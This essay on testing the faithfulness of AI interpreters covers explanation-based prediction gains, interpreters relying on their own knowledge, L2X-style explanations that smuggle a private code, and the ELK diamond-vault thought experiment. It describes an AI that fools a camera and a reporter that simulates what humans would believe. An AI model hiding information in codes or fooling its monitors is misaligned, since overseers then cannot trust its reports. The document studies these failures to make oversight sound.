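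On general questions about related topics, the reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of this gain came from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the reader improved just as much in the phase without an explanation, because training had made the model's answers more consistent. On the other two, the reasoning's contribution grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On a broad collection of exam questions, the reader's accuracy did not improve.

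A planted hint is probably an easier target because the reasoning only has to show whether one known thing mattered. A reader predicting the answer to a general question may also need to know what else the model believes. Training didn't carry over to all hints. On exam questions with another model, Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one.

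### What a gain shows about faithfulness

A gain shows that an explanation contains information this reader can use on these questions, but the explanation may still name the wrong cause. If it attributes refusals to low income when they depend on debt, it will still help readers wherever the two occur together. A gain is therefore better evidence of faithfulness when the test questions separate causes that usually occur together.

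The lack of a gain is also ambiguous, because readers may already know what a faithful explanation describes. The table gives made-up results for three readers who were given the same true explanation of a loan model.

| Reader | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | 60% | 80% | 20 | 50% |
| Loan officer | 90% | 91% | 1 | 10% |
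| Strong language model | 98% | 98% | 0 | 0% |

The explanation is equally faithful in all three rows. We can't tell from the strong reader's result alone whether an explanation is true but redundant, or vague and useless. Normalising the gain doesn't solve this, and it makes the result less stable. With 100 test questions and a starting accuracy of 98%, one more correct prediction is a normalised gain of 50%. A clear loss of accuracy is more informative. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, for example, the trained explanations made the strongest readers less accurate.

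A strong reader's results are more informative when the questions are harder. Hase and Potts kept only those general questions on which the primary model and the reader disagreed about the right answer, so the reader couldn't predict correctly by giving its own answer. If researchers instead select questions that the reader predicted wrongly, the reader has to repeat the phase without explanations after the selection, because its accuracy on those questions can rise by chance. A reader that guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions will get about 50 wrong, and if it guesses again on those 50, it will get about 25 right. Its accuracy on the selected questions would rise from 0% to 50% even if the explanations were useless.

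## What can go wrong when the interpreter is itself opaque

Even when an interpreter helps people predict the loan model's decisions, they usually can't follow how the interpreter reaches its own answers. If people need an interpreter because the loan model is opaque, then by the same reasoning they need a second interpreter to explain the first, since the first is normally a neural network too. They would then need a third to explain the second, and so on.

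In a 2017 talk in Sydney, Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, suggested that we might end up training one system to give answers and another to explain them. He compared this with people, who often decide first and explain only when asked, so their explanation may not be the true one. *Explaining to humans*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, argues that if deep learning produces the explainer, nobody will understand how the explainer works, and the worries about the first system will apply to it too.

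Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to building a second model to explain an opaque one. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know which explanations are wrong. She concludes that they can trust neither model, and engineers have two models to troubleshoot. She also argues that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original, and people could read the explanation instead. But an exact copy of an opaque model is just as opaque, so this works only for explanations small enough to read.

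Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, defends a less demanding standard in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. She thinks people need to understand an AI system only well enough to use it safely, and she compares this to using a chainsaw. She doesn't fully understand how a chainsaw works, but the manual tells her how to avoid cutting her fingers, so she would rather cut down a tree with one than spend five hours with a handsaw.

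The analogy works because people who understand chainsaws wrote the manual. Kim's method is also fairly simple. It measures how much a concept, such as stripes, raises the probability of an output, such as "zebra", and rejects any concept whose effect is no different from that of a random pattern. An interpreter made from a large neural network is more like a manual by an unknown author, so someone has to test its warnings too.

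Kim aims to find out when a system is unsafe. Conscious Entities accepts that this is more practical than proving a system reliable. If an interpreter reports that a cancer classifier reacts to a bluish tint in the images, doctors can see that something is wrong. If it reports nothing suspicious, the classifier may be sound or the interpreter may have failed to detect a fault. An opaque interpreter can mislead people in at least three ways, and each needs a different test.

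### Answers from the interpreter's own knowledge

Suppose an interpreter predicts that a loan model would refuse an applicant with two missed payments. It may have learned this from the loan model's records, or it may be predicting what most lenders would do. General knowledge about lending works well for predicting typical decisions, but it can fail when the loan model does something unusual, which is often what people want to find out about.

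*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) looks for this problem in interpreters that describe a primary model's activations. It tests two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model, usually without extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about all the activations in one layer. The test questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country.

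With the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B as both primary model and interpreter, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly on average and Patchscopes answered 38%. The same Llama model also scored 64% when it received only the text, without activations. With Ministral-8B, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% with LIT.

The researchers then trained another network to rebuild the text from the activations. When Llama answered from the rebuilt text, it did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question. A good score on such questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the text, but not that the interpreter has found anything the primary model added. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends choosing test tasks that are hard for a model that reads only the text, and checking whether rebuilding the text would be enough to solve them.

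To separate the primary model's knowledge from the interpreter's, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the primary model on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other characteristics. The interpreter, LIT, had never seen these biographies. When the characteristics fitted the stereotypes that a name suggests, LIT gave the right country in 72% of cases. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the characteristics among the people, and to 0% when both the people and their characteristics were fantastical. With the shuffled data, LIT's answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the primary model had learned.

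These failures might also occur because a fact in the primary model's weights may not appear in the activations that the interpreter receives, in which case no interpreter could recover it. But this can't explain the results when the researchers reversed the roles and trained only the interpreter on the fantasy facts. LIT then gave the "correct" characteristics in 12% to 45% of cases. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each characteristic had at most ten possible values, but the interpreter could have learned those values only from its own training.

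LIT learns to answer general questions, whereas the interpreters for hypothetical inputs learn from one primary model's recorded responses. Training on these responses corrects the interpreter wherever they include the primary model's unusual behavior, but elsewhere the interpreter may predict typical behavior instead. A good test therefore uses inputs that the two models would answer differently, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest. Suppose the loan model accepts applicants with two missed payments, but the interpreter would refuse them if it were deciding itself. If the interpreter correctly predicts that the loan model will accept them, that is good evidence that it has learned about the loan model.

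### Explanations that carry a code

An interpreter can also do well in training by using its explanations as a code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this in methods that explain an answer by selecting the parts of an input that matter. One network, the selector, sees a whole image and picks some pixels. Another, the predictor, sees only those pixels and has to give the answer. Training adjusts both networks together to maximise

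average of [ log p(y | selected pixels) − λ × number of selected pixels ]

where y is the correct answer, p is the predictor's probability for it, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more pixels. Some methods fix the number of pixels instead.

One such method, L2X, had to explain images of handwritten digits by selecting a single pixel from each. The predictor still named the digit correctly in 96.0% of cases. A single pixel's value contains far too little information for this, but its position among the image's 784 pixels can encode the digit. The selector recognises the digit, then picks a pixel in one place for a 3 and another for a 7, and the predictor learns what each place means. A user who saw the pixel and the high accuracy might wrongly conclude that the pixel was important.

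To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels. Because the pattern of hidden pixels was random, it contained no code, and the evaluator could learn only from the visible pixels. They also built REAL-X, a method that trains its predictor this way from the start.

| Method | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
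|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator did little better than guessing when given the pixels L2X selected. The researchers repeated the test on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75% to 54%. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's was 3.57.

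Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a factor that determines which others matter. Suppose the loan model uses only income if an applicant has missed no payments, and only debt otherwise. The selector can use the missed payments to choose whether to pass on just the income or just the debt, and the predictor can infer from which one it receives whether the applicant has missed payments. The explanation then omits missed payments, although they affect every decision. In one artificial dataset with this structure, L2X selected the determining factor in only 24% of cases, while REAL-X always did.

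Explanations in words carry the same danger if one network writes them and another learns to decode them, as in the natural-language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that rebuilding an activation from the text shows only that the text contained enough information to do so. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing one claim at a time in the explanations of a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The rebuilt activations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a specific claim noticeably affected the score for only about 2% of the 1,517 tested. The true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive, but most of the score clearly came from the explanations' general theme.

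Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. In all five runs, the two networks developed private codes in which false statements helped the second network rebuild the activation. When an independently trained network replaced the second one, it relied much less on the false statements but just as much on the true ones.

It is less clear that large autoencoders use private codes. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an unrelated model reword one autoencoder's explanations, which barely affected the rebuilt activations. A private code would probably not have survived the rewording. The explanations did have another weakness. They matched the right activation better than versions with one false claim did in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which could easily be luck because 50% is expected by chance.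 They matched it better than explanations from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons.

When developers train an interpreter together with the model that reads its explanations, the two can develop a code that other readers wouldn't understand. A high score from that reader is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are clear, and developers need to test them on a reader that wasn't part of the training. An interpreter that only predicts recorded responses avoids this risk because it isn't trained with a reader.

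### What the trainers would believe

When people supply the correct answers for an interpreter's training, the interpreter may learn to predict what those people would say instead of describing the primary model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after various sequences of actions, and chooses actions that lead to a picture that looks good. Some of these sequences might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake one. To predict that picture, the AI must in some sense represent the theft.

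The proposed solution is an interpreter, here called the reporter, that uses the AI's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could succeed:

- The direct translator converts the AI's own understanding of the situation into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

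| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture so well that no person would notice | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like those in the first two rows, so both reporters have the same loss. If the trainers make mistakes, the loss even favours the human simulator. For example, if the picture misleads them in 10 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

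Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training data. One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then give the true answers. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training them might take far more computing power than training the original AI.

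Another idea is to reward a property that the direct translator has and the human simulator lacks. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. But a human simulator could earn this reward without becoming more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations that fit the picture. The post *two challenges for elk* adds that a reporter has to distinguish what the AI believes from other things the AI represents. For example, the guarding AI might represent both where the diamond is and where a guard will think it is.

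This argument is about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method after a single plausible counterexample, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They show that a reporter's correct answers on easy questions don't determine its answers on hard ones.

An interpreter trained on recorded responses largely avoids this problem. If people expect the loan model to refuse an applicant but the recorded response is an offer, predicting a refusal increases the interpreter's loss. The problem arises when the labels come from someone's judgement, as with written explanations and questions such as whether a model suspected it was being tested. The judge may also be another AI, like the investigating agent in the experiments on real conversations.

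### Ending the regress with experiments

The main reply to the regress is that people can compare a predicted response with the real one. They can run the loan model on an altered application without understanding either model or needing a second interpreter.

Such checks also put a number on the remaining risk. If the interpreter is wrong at rate ε, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is

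(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the interpreter's error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An investigator who finds no errors in 300 checks can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of checks.

| Random checks, none with an error | Limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
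|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 300 checks would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The checks take a lot of compute for a language model. With 30 replies before and 30 after each edit, 300 checks would require 18,000 runs.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the ones checked. Suppose the interpreter is wrong about everyone with more than five missed payments, and one applicant in 1,000 belongs to this group. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them. The limit would still be correct, because the overall error rate is only 0.1%. But if a recession increases the group to one applicant in 20, the error rate rises to 5%. The limit also stops applying if the bank updates the loan model.

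Searching for inputs that get a favourable answer makes the problem worse. In the diamond example, the AI compares many plans, and one that fools the reporter looks as good as a safe one. A search through enough plans can find rare mistakes that random checks would almost never reveal. Investigators can search for such mistakes themselves, but if they find none, the calculation above does not give a limit, because they did not choose the cases at random.

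Experiments also end the regress only for claims they can test, and they usually can't test written accounts of a model's internal reasoning. Even a simple test may need another opaque model to judge whether a behaviour appears in thousands of replies. People can check that judge on a sample of the replies, so the regress doesn't restart, but the judge is another possible source of error.

### Making the interpreter easier to check

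An interpreter can be asked to state how sure it is, but its answer may be unreliable. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this remedy in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, using four interpreters that had to name a secret word from a primary model's activations. Their stated confidence, from 0 to 100, was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One interpreter answered "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong.

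The researchers got a much better measure of confidence by asking the interpreter the same question 20 times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. Correct answers then had higher confidence than incorrect ones in 72% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the interpreter. If the researchers knew the 20 possible words, they could have the interpreter score each one, which raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65% and gave the best measure of confidence.

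Repeating the question takes 20 times as much computing. Scoring the options requires a list of possible answers, which an investigator looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. Agreement also doesn't rule out a consistent mistake, since an interpreter that relies on its own knowledge of lending may give the same wrong answer 20 times.

Another remedy is to make part of the interpreter readable. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes an interpreter made of two networks. The first turns the primary model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the second uses only this list to answer questions about the primary model's behaviour. People can inspect the list to see what an answer could have depended on. The method predicted behaviour better than LIT, which has no such list, so readability need not reduce accuracy. But people still have to find out what each concept means,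 and the second network remains opaque. Because the list connects two trained networks, it could also carry a code, as the single pixels did. The separate blocks in Causal Proxy Models have a similar limit. People can tell which block stores the information about food, but nobody can read its 192 numbers.

A simpler interpreter has less knowledge of its own to draw on. In one of their experiments with invented people, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. The probe was right in 18% to 38% of cases, depending on the characteristic, about the same as LIT's 15% to 33%. LIT's network had itself learned the invented facts, but the probe had no other source of information about these people, so its correct answers are more likely to have come from the activations. However, each probe answers only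 one question and needs its own labelled examples.

A simple interpreter can also misrepresent a complicated primary model. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a simple linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. Outsiders could investigate this by running COMPAS on altered cases if it were not proprietary.

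People can also train several interpreters and accept an answer only when they agree. Suppose two interpreters each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions and are wrong about only 1.2% of those. But interpreters trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each interpreter's errors are shared and the rest are independent, they are wrong about 5.8% of the questions they agree on. A second interpreter therefore helps most when it has different training data. Adding one also roughly doubles the cost of training, and someone still has to run the primary model on the questions where the two disagree.

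Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the interpreter activations from several layers and positions. Together with other changes, this reduced false claims and improved results on tests that resemble real audits. Training for longer was a less reliable way to improve the interpreter, because all the results improved early on but some of the audit results later got worse.

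### Making the primary model readable

Rudin would avoid the regress by using a primary model that people can read. She reports that three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped her team correct the data. She argues that opaque models are often not significantly more accurate on tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications.

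Companies bear some of the cost of switching to simple rules, because they can charge for a secret formula but not easily for three published rules. Someone also has to replace the models already in use, and Kim responded to that proposal in Quanta Magazine with "good luck with that". For a restaurant review or a conversation with a chatbot, no short set of rules does the same job as a language model.

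Developers can instead make chosen parts of a language model readable. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, further with an extra loss that rewarded it for keeping certain information easy to extract from its activations. With 64 chosen words, a new probe could then tell whether a word was present with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training (0.5 is chance). The model's average loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.01, so it gave the correct next word about 1% less probability. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which corresponds to 13% to 18% less probability.

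This gives people a way to check an opaque interpreter's claims about the chosen information. In one test, an adversary rewrote explanations so that they contained false claims but still scored well on rebuilding the activations. The probe detected the false claims with a score of 0.95, while a probe on the model without the extra training scored 0.51. However, developers have to decide in advance what the model should keep readable, so the check doesn't help with influences they didn't think to include.
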